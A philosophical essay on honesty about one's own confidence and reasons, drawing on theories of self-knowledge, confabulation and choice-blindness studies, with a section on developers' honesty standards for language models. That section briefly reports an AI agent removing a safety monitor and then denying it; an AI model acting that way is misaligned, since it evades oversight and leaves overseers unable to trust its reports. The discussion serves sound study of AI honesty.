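The careful referee had no wish to be 80% sure rather than 60%, so self-deception doesn't explain her mistake. Whether she is to blame depends on how much effort she should have made. Bernard Williams's virtue of accuracy, which Byerly describes as a concern with doing the best one can to get to the truth, applies here because "I am 80% sure" is a factual claim about the referee herself. If she makes it carelessly, she has failed in accuracy, as she would have by misreading the paper's sample size, though she may still have been entirely sincere.

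Whether the referee is to blame depends partly on what checks were available to her. To check her confidence, she could have imagined betting on the paper, which takes a few seconds, or looked up how often she had been right in the past when she said "80%". Her reasons are harder to check. She can ask herself whether she would have objected to the same statistics in a paper that supported her own work, but her answer may be as unreliable as her original explanation. It is therefore easier to blame someone for misreporting her confidence than for misreporting her reasons.

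How much checking she owes the editor also depends on the stakes. Miller distinguishes forthrightness, which is giving people the information one owes them, from frankness, which is sharing more than duty requires. Byerly suggests that the duty to share one's perspective typically arises when doing so can determine whether someone forms a true or false belief, and that it grows with the importance of the subject. Someone who tells a friend she is "90% sure" that a film starts at eight has little reason to examine her confidence, but a referee has much more reason to do so when her percentage may decide whether a young researcher gets a job.

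A referee is also more blameworthy if she had grounds to doubt her own explanations, as she would if she had heard about the experiments on how often people misreport their reasons.

Carelessness is sometimes dishonest, though nothing so far shows this. The referee described earlier has never asked herself how sure she is, and enters 80 because it seems respectable. King counts bullshitting as a form of dishonesty, and defines it as presenting oneself as taking part in an inquiry aimed at truth when one isn't. By entering a percentage on the form, the referee implies that she has given it some thought. She may not know how confident she is, but she knows she made up the number, and she is misrepresenting that fact. She could have been honest without learning anything more about herself, by leaving the box empty or writing "only a guess".

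Byerly's variation on one of Miller's examples is harder to classify. A wife asks her husband whether he went home with another woman, and he ignores the question. He doesn't care whether she finds out, but he isn't trying to mislead her. Miller's definition gives no clear reason to call him dishonest, since he doesn't favor her being wrong. A referee may be equally indifferent to whether her percentage is right, but unlike the husband, she gives an answer and lets the editor rely on it.

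People can also reduce how much they need to know about themselves by claiming less. When a referee writes "the sample is too small", she makes a claim about the paper, whereas "the sample size is what convinced me" is a claim about herself. If she has no good way to check the second claim, she can make only the first. When journals ask about conflicts of interest, they can partly avoid the same problem by asking whether a referee has published work that the paper contradicts, rather than whether the contradiction influenced her. She can check her list of publications, and the editor can then judge the risk of bias without relying on her insight into her own motives.

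### A similar disagreement about humility

Philosophers who write about intellectual humility also disagree about how much attention a virtuous person has to pay to herself. Humility is close enough to honesty that philosophers have used the same example for both. Mary is talking to someone she wants to impress. The other person mentions a book as though everybody knew it, and Mary says she has never heard of it. King presents this as honesty, and Whitcomb and colleagues present it as typical of humility.

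According to Whitcomb and colleagues, an intellectually humble person is appropriately attentive to her intellectual limitations and "owns" them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, a bad memory and a tendency to jump to conclusions. She should be aware of them when they matter, if only implicitly, and she also has to respond well to them. Their example of someone who responds badly is a new associate dean who recognizes that he is terrible at calculating budgets, but overspends drastically and then blames his staff.

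Robert Roberts and Jay Wood's account involves much less self-examination. They think humility is largely a matter of being unusually unconcerned with one's own intellectual status and entitlements, especially when an interest in knowledge displaces that concern. Such a person thinks about her subject rather than herself.

Whitcomb and colleagues give the counterexample of Professor P, a brilliant philosopher so absorbed in the pursuit of knowledge that he never thinks about status. Whenever someone confronts him with a mistake, he tries to justify it or explain it away. He has the low concern for status that Roberts and Wood describe, but he isn't humble.

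This is a good objection to their definition, but it doesn't show that humble people have to monitor themselves. Professor P's problem is how he reacts when other people find his mistakes. He could fix that by taking their objections seriously, which mostly means thinking harder about his arguments. A person who habitually checked her claims and listened to critics could correct most of her errors without keeping track of her weaknesses. She would have more trouble with faults that appear only as a pattern over many years, such as hasty inference, though a candid colleague might notice those too.

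Looking outward in this way helps less with honesty about oneself. Other people can find the errors in the referee's argument, but an editor who wants to know how sure the referee is usually has only the referee's word to go on. Whitcomb and colleagues begin their paper with Robert Nozick's complaint that philosophers write as though they had settled their subject, though each has a fairly good idea where his view is weak and which of his assumptions make him uneasy. Readers can find a weak argument without the author's help, but they are unlikely to learn that he felt uneasy about it unless he tells them. Honesty therefore seems to require more attention to oneself than humility does, at least for people who want to tell others how confident they are.

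### What developers ask of language models

Some developers have published standards of honesty for their models. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version in October 2026. The company organized this version around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

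The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier contains detailed rules on the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the older rules are a reasonable guide to what the company wants, though some of the wording has changed. By default, the model must not make intentionally untrue statements or deliberately withhold information that would change the user's understanding of the truth. This rule resembles Miller's and King's definitions, and a model that was innocently wrong about itself would not break it.

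OpenAI also wanted the model to be forthright about its "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions", which require different amounts of self-knowledge to report. Capabilities require the least, because a model can learn from documentation or test results that it is good at translation and bad at counting, just as an outside observer could. Reporting actions needn't require introspection either. If the model has deleted a file or sent an email, there is usually a record, and it can be honest by checking the record and reporting what is there. OpenAI asked for an account of side effects as well, with a more detailed audit trail if the user wants one.

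Models don't always meet even these demands. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the current Spec. A week earlier, the company said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If the agent still had access to a record of the removal, the difficulty of knowing oneself can't explain its denial. If it had lost that access, it may have been more like a person who has forgotten what she did.

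A model can often be forthright about what it knows by answering the question, for example by stating the boiling point of ethanol. Saying "I don't know" at the right times is harder, because the model needs some way to tell questions it can answer from those to which it can only give a plausible reply.

Confidence raises the same difficulty more sharply. A developer could train a model to say "80%" for the types of question it gets right 80% of the time. Users would find these figures helpful, and the model could produce them by recognizing the type of question, without detecting anything about its own uncertainty. But then it would give the same figure for two questions of the same type even if it was nearly certain of one answer and almost guessing at the other. If "its confidence" means the model's uncertainty about the answer it is giving, the model has to know something about itself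 to comply.

OpenAI's request that the model explain its thinking clearly is ambiguous in a similar way. The model could comply by giving good grounds for its answer, as the referee does when she says the sample is too small. Or the request could require the model to say what actually led to the answer, which it can do only if it knows what that was. Users may not be able to tell which kind of explanation they are getting, because OpenAI allowed the model to keep its reasoning trace private.

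OpenAI's 2025 rules on how the model reports its opinions don't seem to assume that it has any self-knowledge. In one example, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. OpenAI accepts either "I don't have any opinions on that" or a reply in which the model says it believes the topic is complex. It also accepts a simple "No" if an app's developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model can choose among these replies by working out what role it is playing, without finding out whether it has any leaning on the subject. But "I don't have any opinions on that" is a claim about the model itself, and it would be false if the model had a stable leaning that shaped its other answers.

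OpenAI also allowed exceptions to the rule against lying, which developers could explicitly override. In one reply it considered acceptable, a bot called Fred, whose developer has told it to conceal that it runs on GPT-4, tells a user who asks that it isn't sure. Miller thinks that misleading the Nazi at the door is dishonest, but that other virtues can justify it. Fred's reply likewise seems to be a permitted departure from honesty rather than an example of it, whether or not the developer has a good enough reason. So "I'm not sure" may reflect an instruction and tell the user nothing about what the model knows.

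Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for its model Claude. It wants Claude to apply broad principles with good judgment instead of following rules mechanically, and it reserves fixed rules for a few high-stakes behaviors. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies on rules of action. Byerly's question about skill becomes practical if a developer wants a model to have an honest character. A model might never try to mislead anyone and still misreport its uncertainty, because its training gave it no way to detect that uncertainty. Training it to be more scrupulous wouldn't obviously help. It would need to learn the skill of detecting its uncertainty, and experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can.

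## How could anyone know the reasons behind her own beliefs?

If the editor asks the referee whether she believes the paper is flawed, and then asks why she believes it, she can usually answer both questions without hesitating. Many philosophers think she has a way of knowing what she believes that nobody else could use, but far fewer think she has such a way of knowing why she believes it.

Keeling's doctoral thesis, *Knowing Our Reasons* (2018), begins with a conversation in a supermarket. A friend asks Keeling what she believes the weather will be like, and she says it will be sunny. The friend, who knows that rain is forecast, asks why she believes that. Keeling replies that the clouds look fine. She doesn't seem to observe herself in giving either answer. But the second answer appears to explain how she came to hold a belief, or why she still holds it, and it is puzzling that she could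 learn this by thinking about clouds.

### How the referee might know what she believes

David Armstrong thought people have an inner sense that works much like eyesight. On his theory, the referee's belief that the paper is flawed is a state of her brain. A scanning process in her brain detects this state and produces a second belief, that she has the first. The process can be wrong, just as eyesight can. It detects only her own mental states because her brain isn't connected to anybody else's in the right way.

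In Gareth Evans's procedure, the referee does whatever she would normally do to decide whether the paper is flawed, and if she concludes that it is, she can say that she believes so without needing a scanner. Evans claimed that anyone who does this necessarily gains knowledge of her own mind. Silins, in *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, argues that this claim is too strong. A judgement can be a slip that doesn't reflect what a person believes the rest of the time. And if the editor asks what the referee believed when she wrote her report, the referee shouldn't answer by reassessing the paper, because she might form a new belief instead of discovering the old one.

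Silins still thinks that judging something gives a person good, though fallible, reason to think that she believes it. This would explain why it is irrational to judge "the paper is flawed, and I don't believe that it is flawed", even though both halves could be true. Judging the first half gives the referee grounds for rejecting the second.

It is less clear why a conclusion about a paper should entitle her to a conclusion about herself. Kinakin's *Essays in the Philosophy of Motivation, Normativity, and Self-knowledge* (2024) summarizes Alex Byrne's answer, which is that she follows the rule "if p, believe that you believe that p". She can't follow this rule until she believes the paper is flawed, so she ends up with a true belief about herself even if the paper is sound. The rule therefore works even though a paper's flaws are weak evidence that she believes it is flawed. It doesn't work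 for other people's beliefs, because if she reasoned "the paper is flawed, so the editor believes that it is", she would often be wrong. Byrne can therefore explain how she has a way of knowing her own beliefs that doesn't work for anyone else's, without supposing that she looks inward.

Richard Moran and Matthew Boyle agree that she answers by thinking about the paper, but they don't regard this as a way to collect information about herself. On their view, called agentialism, she knows what she believes because it is up to her to make up her mind. If she could learn her own belief only from evidence about herself, as a spectator would, that would be a failure of rationality as well as an inconvenience. Boyle even objects to the idea that people have "access" to their beliefs. According to *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, he thinks this idea already treats a person as alienated from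 her own mind.

Boyle holds that believing something and believing that one believes it are normally not two separate conditions that some process has to link. His view is a kind of constitutivism, the theory that self-knowledge is part of what it is to have a belief, at least for a rational person. Constitutivists don't have to describe a procedure, because on their view the referee has nothing to find out. Sydney Shoemaker held that anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it, provided she is rational enough and has the concept of belief. Silins doubts this because some philosophers deny that beliefs exist. One of them could be rational and understand the concept without ever believing that she believes anything.

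Other philosophers think people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's. Gilbert Ryle held that the referee merely has more data about herself than about others. Quassim Cassam thinks people infer their attitudes from evidence, which can include feelings and mental images as well as behavior. The referee might notice that she has started drafting a rejection, or that she winces at the abstract, and conclude that she thinks the paper is flawed.

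Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge*, argues that people use a single mental faculty to interpret everybody, themselves included. It has to work from sensory information, which in a person's own case includes the words and images that run through her head. The referee hears herself think "what a mess" and interprets this as a belief that the paper is flawed. She doesn't notice that she is interpreting, because the faculty has a built-in assumption that if she thinks she is in some mental state, she is.

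Carruthers relies partly on experiments in which students write essays in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Afterwards, students who feel they chose freely to write the essay report much weaker opposition, or even support, while those who feel they had little choice do not. Carruthers thinks the first group choose the answer that makes them feel better about what they wrote, and take themselves to mean it, although they haven't really changed their minds. If they had direct access to their old belief, they would realize they were lying, and would presumably feel worse.

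These results are harder to explain by inner sense than by transparency. Carruthers sees no plausible way for the question about fees to give the students a new belief. But on Evans's procedure, a student answers a question about her beliefs by thinking about fees, so she may reach a new conclusion, distorted by her wish to feel better.

### Why the basis is harder

Philosophers disagree about what makes a consideration the basis of a belief. Keeling (2022), in *Believing for a Reason is (at Least) Nearly Self-Intimating*, describes two conditions they often propose. The causal condition is that the reason must have produced the belief or, more plausibly, must sustain it now. The other is that the believer must take the reason to be a good one. Keeling accepts both, and both seem to be involved when the referee says she believes the paper is flawed "because the sample was small". She offers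 the small sample as a reason to doubt the paper and implies that it is what makes her doubt it.

She can reread the paper to find out whether the sample was too small. This tells her what would support her belief, but not why she holds it, since she might have been just as confident if the sample had been ten times larger. In that case, she has cited a good reason that isn't her own. Thinking harder about the paper may not help, and it can even change her reasons, because the sample size may convince her more as she thinks about it. The small sample would then be a reason for her belief today, even though it wasn't one when she wrote her report.

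Brie Gertler concludes that people have no special first-person way of knowing their reasons. Kinakin sets out her argument in three steps: the explanation of a belief is its cause, people can learn about causes only by inference, and a special first-person way of knowing would not involve inference. Gertler uses an example from the psychologist Timothy Wilson, who thinks how good a bowl of cereal with strawberries would taste and then gets up from the couch to get some food. An unconscious desire to eat may have caused both the thought and the trip to the kitchen, even though it feels to him as though the thought made him get up. He can know in a first-person way that he had the thought, and when, but he has to infer what it caused.

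The referee's inner sense would have the same problem. It might detect her irritation, her thought about the sample, and which came first, but not which of the two sustains her belief. A scanner that could detect one mental state sustaining another is possible, but Armstrong would need to show that people have one.

Byrne's rule doesn't extend to reasons either. The equivalent would be "if the small sample is a good reason to think the paper is flawed, believe that you think so because of the small sample". A referee who follows this rule must take the sample to be a good reason, but she can still be wrong about what sustains her belief. The new rule therefore lacks the original's protection against error.

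Agentialists can say that the referee knows her reasons because she makes up her mind based on them. This is plausible if she has just weighed the evidence and her verdict depended on it. But if she would have reached the same verdict whatever the statistics looked like, her deliberation didn't affect it, and she may not have noticed. Kinakin grants that people are rational creatures who try to settle their beliefs by reasoning, but he points out that the attempt can fail, and that someone can wonder whether it has failed without disowning her reasons.

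A constitutivist could make self-awareness part of having a reason, as Ram Neta does when he argues that a belief rests on a reason partly because the believer represents it that way. Other philosophers, including Kieran Setiya and Adam Leite, have argued that a belief rests on a reason whenever the believer takes it to be a good one. The referee could then learn what her belief rests on by considering the paper. But if she took the statistics to be a good reason, her belief would count as resting on them even if they made no difference to it. An editor who asks why she rejected a paper often wants to know whether better statistics would change her mind, and he couldn't learn that from a basis of this kind.

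Only philosophers who think self-knowledge rests on evidence have no extra difficulty explaining how people know their reasons. On their view, the referee can infer that the small sample probably convinced her, because small samples are a standard reason to doubt a paper and she thinks in standard ways. This inference is weak if she has something personal at stake. She would do better to check her old reports to see whether she objected to small samples when she liked the conclusions.

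### Keeling's method

Keeling rejects the orthodox view, arguing in *Knowing our Reasons* (2021) that people at least sometimes learn their reasons in a distinctive first-person way. Her method, which she also defends in *The transparency method and knowing our reasons* (2019), extends Evans's. To find out why she believes the paper is flawed, the referee asks what good reasons there are to believe that it is flawed. She answers that the sample was small, and then says that this is her reason.

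The last step needs a defense, and Kinakin reconstructs Keeling's. If a basis must be something the believer takes to be a good reason, then the referee partly makes the small sample her basis by judging it to be a good reason. She is aware of this judgement because she makes it, much as people know what they are doing when they act intentionally. She also assumes in the background that what she takes to be a good reason generally becomes her reason. According to Keeling, this assumption shapes her experience, so that she is aware of her judgement *as* her reason. Similarly, someone who knows about apples sees a Royal Gala where another person sees a round red object.

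Keeling also argues that inference is the wrong way to answer "why do you believe that?", because the answer should give a justification as well as an explanation. Someone who believes it will rain could reply that her perceptual mechanism detected patterns in the sky and produced a belief. This may be true, but it is an odd reply, and Keeling thinks this is because it doesn't justify anything.

Kinakin answers that a person can infer her own reasons and still offer a justification. Suppose the referee judges that the small sample is a good reason to doubt the paper. She knows that what she judges to be a good reason usually is her reason, so she concludes that it probably is here. She has then told the editor both what is wrong with the paper and why she thinks the problem influenced her. This seems a good answer, as long as she has evidence that her judgements usually do influence her.

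His main objection is that Keeling's method shows the referee only what she judges to be a good reason, not that this judgement sustains her belief. If her background assumption supplies the missing justification, she is relying on inference after all. If it only affects her experience, she could have the same experience even when the statistics made no difference to her belief.

Keeling could reply that the referee doesn't need to be aware of the causal link, as long as the link exists and the referee's method usually identifies it correctly. She suggests the reasons that come to mind most vividly tend to be the ones that move people. Kinakin responds that Keeling still has to establish this, and that experiments on how often people invent their reasons count against it. Keeling also wants more than reliability, since she thinks that naming a reason should make sense from the referee's own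 point of view.

The case of the referee who was annoyed by a challenge to her earlier work seems to support Kinakin's objection. She thought of the statistics because she was looking for something to put in the report. She could follow Keeling's method conscientiously and still give the wrong answer. The method could still sometimes yield knowledge, just as people can know by sight that a barn is red even though a trick of the light could fool them. But if she has grounds to suspect her own motives, repeating the method won't settle what her reasons were.

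### Could a reason be hidden from the person who has it?

In her 2022 paper, Keeling makes the stronger claim that if an adult with ordinary concepts and powers of reasoning believes something for a reason, she must be in a position to form a justified and true belief about what that reason is. Keeling argues that reasons make a person's beliefs intelligible to her. A belief that seemed to come from nowhere wouldn't be intelligible in this way, even if she could think of good grounds for it.

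She illustrates this with Oscar, whose obsessive-compulsive disorder makes him believe that every table is dirty. One day there really are crumbs on the table, and he sees that they are a good reason to think it dirty. Because his medication has begun to work early, the crumbs also help sustain his belief. Oscar doesn't know this and attributes the belief to his disorder, as usual. Keeling concludes that he doesn't believe that the table is dirty for a reason, even though he meets both the usual conditions. Someone who isn't already persuaded could say that he does believe it for a reason and is mistaken about what that reason is.

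Eslami (2024), in *Knowing One's Own Motivating Reasons*, ties a person's reasons, mainly her reasons for action, to her character instead of to what she can report. A man may think he rebuked a friend for a racist comment because it was offensive, while others can see that he did it because of who made the comment. Eslami thinks that they may know his reason better than he does. Racists can't always detect their own racist motives either, yet people still blame them, and would not blame them in the same way if a poison had caused the behavior.

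The two views classify the referee's rivalry differently. Suppose she thought, "My earlier results were sound, so this paper must be wrong." Then the conflict with her work was a reason in Keeling's sense, and a fairly respectable one. She could find it by asking what counts against the paper. But if resentment moved her without any such thought, and she can't discover it by Keeling's method, Keeling would call the resentment a mere cause of her belief, while Eslami could call it her reason.

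For honesty, however, the classification matters less than it might seem, because if the statistics made no difference to the belief, "I believe it because of the statistics" is false on both views. Keeling claims that people can find the reasons they have, but she accepts that they can also credit themselves with reasons that never influenced them.

She thinks this happens less often than critics suppose, because a reason can be genuine even if something else explains why it was persuasive. In her example, a cat leaves her lap, and she concludes that it dislikes her. She might not have concluded this if she weren't generally suspicious, but the cat's leaving is still her reason. Similarly, a bad-tempered referee might be too quick to reject a paper because its sample is small, but still be right to give the sample size as her reason. This defense doesn't cover a referee who would have rejected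 the paper whatever its sample size.

### An obligation to know one's reasons

Even if people often get their reasons wrong, they might still have a duty to know them. Keeling (2018) argues in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* that people have a rational obligation to be able to explain their attitudes by giving their reasons for holding them, and to know that these are their reasons. If you tell someone that Managua is the capital of Nicaragua and she asks why you think so, she expects an answer such as "a reliable website says so". She would find fault with "no reason", or with "a reliable website says so, although that's not my reason". There are exceptions, such as cravings, which nobody has to justify, and facts, where people can often say they have forgotten how they learned them.

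Keeling uses this obligation to explain why people invent reasons. They want to have met it, so they overlook signs that they had no reason, even when they believe nobody will read their answer. She then argues that if people generally think they have this obligation, they probably do, since otherwise the mistake would be widespread.

This last step is not very convincing. By her own account, people are surprisingly often wrong about their reasons, so they could also be wrong about how well they ought to know them. People might still expect each other to know their reasons simply because listeners find reasons useful.

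Keeling also says the obligation is rational rather than moral, so a person can fail to meet it without being dishonest. If her explanation of why people invent reasons is right, a stricter demand might make people less accurate about their own reasons. A referee who thinks she should always know why she believes something will be tempted to find a reason when the truthful answer is "I'm not sure what convinced me".

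### If honesty required knowledge of the basis

But suppose a person could honestly give a reason for her belief only if she knew that it was her reason. Which people could meet this requirement would depend on which theory of self-knowledge is true.

If Evans's procedure were the only source of self-knowledge, hardly anyone could meet a requirement to know their own reasons, because considering the evidence doesn't reveal what sustains a belief. People could meet a weaker requirement to cite only what they take to be good reasons. The resentful referee would easily meet it too, since the statistics do strike her as a good reason to reject the paper.

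If Keeling is right, most adults could meet the full requirement whenever they had a reason and used her method properly. They wouldn't have to be more reliable about themselves than about other people, and Keeling admits they may not be. Agentialists care more that the referee speaks as the person responsible for the belief, and outside evidence wouldn't put her in that position. If a colleague showed her that she rejects every paper that contradicts her work, she could report this as a fact about herself, but she couldn't use it to justify thinking the paper flawed. Yet an editor deciding how far to trust her would probably find that fact more useful than another paragraph about the statistics.

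Constitutivism, the view that having a reason for a belief involves knowing that reason, would make the requirement too easy to meet. Everyone with a reason would have the required knowledge, including people who lied about their reasons. Someone who sincerely named a reason she didn't have could still fail the requirement, but constitutivists would need another account of how she could tell that she didn't have it.

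If people know their reasons by inference, anyone with enough evidence could meet the requirement, and outside evidence would count as much as any other kind. A referee who had kept her reports for twenty years might know her reasons fairly well, while a new referee might have little more than a guess. A colleague might know either referee's reasons better than she does. Armstrong's theory would also allow outside evidence, because an inner sense is only an instrument, and another might be more accurate.

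On any of these theories, it would be strange to extend the requirement to people who give no reasons. *Unsettling Questions* points out that someone can know by seeing it that there is a pig in front of her, without knowing that this is how she knows. An experienced referee might likewise recognize a bad experimental design without knowing how she did. She could honestly tell the editor that the paper is flawed and, if he asked what had given it away, that she didn't know.

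## How often are people right about their own reasons?

Whether people could meet a requirement to know their own reasons depends partly on how often they identify those reasons correctly. Experimenters can test this by varying something that affects people's choices and then asking them why they chose as they did. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reported a series of such tests, and people did badly in nearly all of them.

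### Stockings and detergent

In the best-known test, interviewers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by things like the knit and the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, and many seemed to find the question strange.

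Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers habitually favor later items over the first ones they see. If so, the last pair of stockings may really have looked sheerer to a shopper by the time she reached it. She would then be right about why she chose it, and wrong only about why it looked sheerer. Or she may have settled on the last pair out of habit and looked for a good quality afterwards. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study.

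In another test, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon". Later, when the experimenters asked for the name of a detergent, students who had memorized that pair were more likely to say "Tide". On average, pairs like this doubled the frequency of the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said things like "My mother uses Tide". At those rates, about half the students who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, so some of these explanations may have been complete. The experiment shows that students as a group overlooked an influence, but not which students it influenced.

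People also reported influences that didn't exist. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had made the scene more moving.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions by judging what would plausibly cause such reactions. If you ask someone why she enjoyed a party, she may say that she liked the people, because people generally enjoy parties when they like the people there. She may use private information only to check quickly that nobody she strongly dislikes came. On this theory, people are right whenever the real cause is obvious.

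The theory predicts that outsiders will do just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long file on someone applying to be a counselor at a crisis center. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers judged the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgements. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

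| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were very accurate about what affected their judgement of the applicant's intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. For the other judgements, both groups were about equally bad. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's, which is close to the standard Aoki and colleagues later set for language models.

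Each of these correlations compares group averages for only five details, so the low ones are imprecise. Averaging could also hide some self-knowledge. If readers differed in what impressed them and knew how they differed, observers could still match the average without knowing anything about a particular reader.

### Does the match with observers show that people infer their reasons?

A shopper and an observer can give the same reason for the shopper's choice even if she didn't infer it from a theory. Suppose the shopper uses Keeling's transparency method, explaining why she prefers a pair of stockings by considering what is good about it. An observer can imagine being in the shop and consider the same question. Both will mention sheerness, but the shopper hasn't applied a theory about what influences shoppers. Her being wrong doesn't show that she inferred her answer either, since people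 also misjudge things they can see. The findings show that her method is fallible without establishing what it is.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection to the usual interpretation of the stocking study. It holds that sceptics test whether people know the causes of a decision process, although introspection is aimed at the process itself, and that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. A shopper might therefore introspect well as she compares the stockings and still not know that their position affected her.

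This defends introspection by limiting what it can reveal. It does little to help someone who has to give her reasons honestly, because people usually ask for them afterwards and want to know what made the difference.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

The stocking study cannot show that any particular shopper gave a false explanation, since some people would have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to avoid this problem. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and, on some rounds, asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen rounds, he secretly handed them the rejected photograph instead.

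People noticed only 13% of these switches at once, and at most 26% when later reports of having noticed something are included. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Most of them explained a choice they hadn't made, a phenomenon the researchers call choice blindness. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so those features can't have been why they made the original choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they remembered something about their original choice.

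In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) analyzed explanations from a second experiment, in which 80 people detected 27.5% of the switches. They compared 163 explanations of switched choices with 228 explanations of real ones, using word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning, and found very few differences. In their first paper, they had mentioned a radical interpretation of such similarities, that people make up most of their explanations and truthful ones are the exception.

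The similarity between people's explanations of their real choices and of choices they never made doesn't establish that they invent both. Someone who misremembers a phone number may recite it as fluently as someone who remembers it correctly. The comparison does suggest that listeners can't tell from an explanation's wording whether it is true. The experiment also depends on deceiving people about what they chose. The researchers point out that someone who reaches for a bottle of beer seldom ends up holding a glass of milk, so people rarely need to check that they got what they chose.

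People may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed some of the statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor everyone's email to combat terrorism now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters asked people to read aloud and explain some of their answers, including two reversed ones.

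Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. They were more likely to notice a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general did no better than the rest. Keeling quotes one participant who had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent. After the reversal, this participant defended the opposite view and said that "innocents should never be hurt".

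That explanation of the earlier rating is false, but it may accurately describe what the person was thinking when she gave the explanation. Someone who reads a statement that she has apparently endorsed may reconsider it and find that she agrees. Her reason may then be a real basis for her new opinion, even though she is wrong about what she thought five minutes ago. Or she may never have had a settled opinion.

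Just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, switched some of people's answers to political questions and tested whether they noticed. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people detected 40% of the switches. Online, participants let 55% of 4,848 switched answers stand, but they were less confident in these than in their real answers. The researchers interpret this lower confidence as unconscious detection. However, the online survey always moved the switched answers close to the middle of the scale, so some of the difference may reflect lower confidence in lukewarm opinions.

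At the end of the interviews, the experimenters told people that their answers favored the candidate they opposed. None of the Argentine voters changed how they intended to vote, although an earlier study in Sweden found that voting intentions did change. The Argentine voters could be wrong about which answers they had given and still be hard to sway on the choice that mattered to them.

### When people do better

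Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people might do better if coached to pay attention to their thoughts. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tried something similar with the photographs. For one of the three switched choices, the interviewer returned the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how she knew she had decided, but never why she had chosen that face. The student then turned the photograph over.

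After these interviews, students detected 20 of 25 switches (80%), compared with 16 of 48 (33%) without an interview. If vaguer claims to have noticed something are excluded, the figures are 68% and 19%. The study involved only 30 students, and the interviewer knew which photographs had been switched. The researchers reply that they could use the transcripts to check that the interviewer gave no hints about the faces.

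A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested memory for a face. Someone who has spent half an hour recalling the face she chose is more likely to notice that she is holding a picture of somebody else, but she may still be wrong about what attracted her to the face she chose. The interviews therefore show that people can avoid choice blindness with help, but not that they can learn their reasons this way.

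In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested more directly whether people know their own reasons. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. The options differed on nine features, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. Participants then rated how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers used a computer model to find the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights that person had reported.

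The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average of 0.44 for homes, and only three guessed 0.80 or higher. Around half the participants choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. But without such participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films.

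Morris and colleagues also used observers, who saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for judging the weights accurately. The participants still did better, with average correlations 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this is evidence of awareness. It is also compatible with the view of philosophers such as Cassam that people infer their attitudes partly from private evidence. For example, a participant might infer that kitchens mattered to her because she remembers feeling disappointed by a tiny one, a feeling an observer could not see.

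Participants knew less about *how* they had combined the features, for instance whether they had used a shortcut such as looking only at the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and participants' ratings of their own insight didn't predict it. A referee who feels she understands herself well therefore has little reason to trust her explanations more than other people trust theirs.

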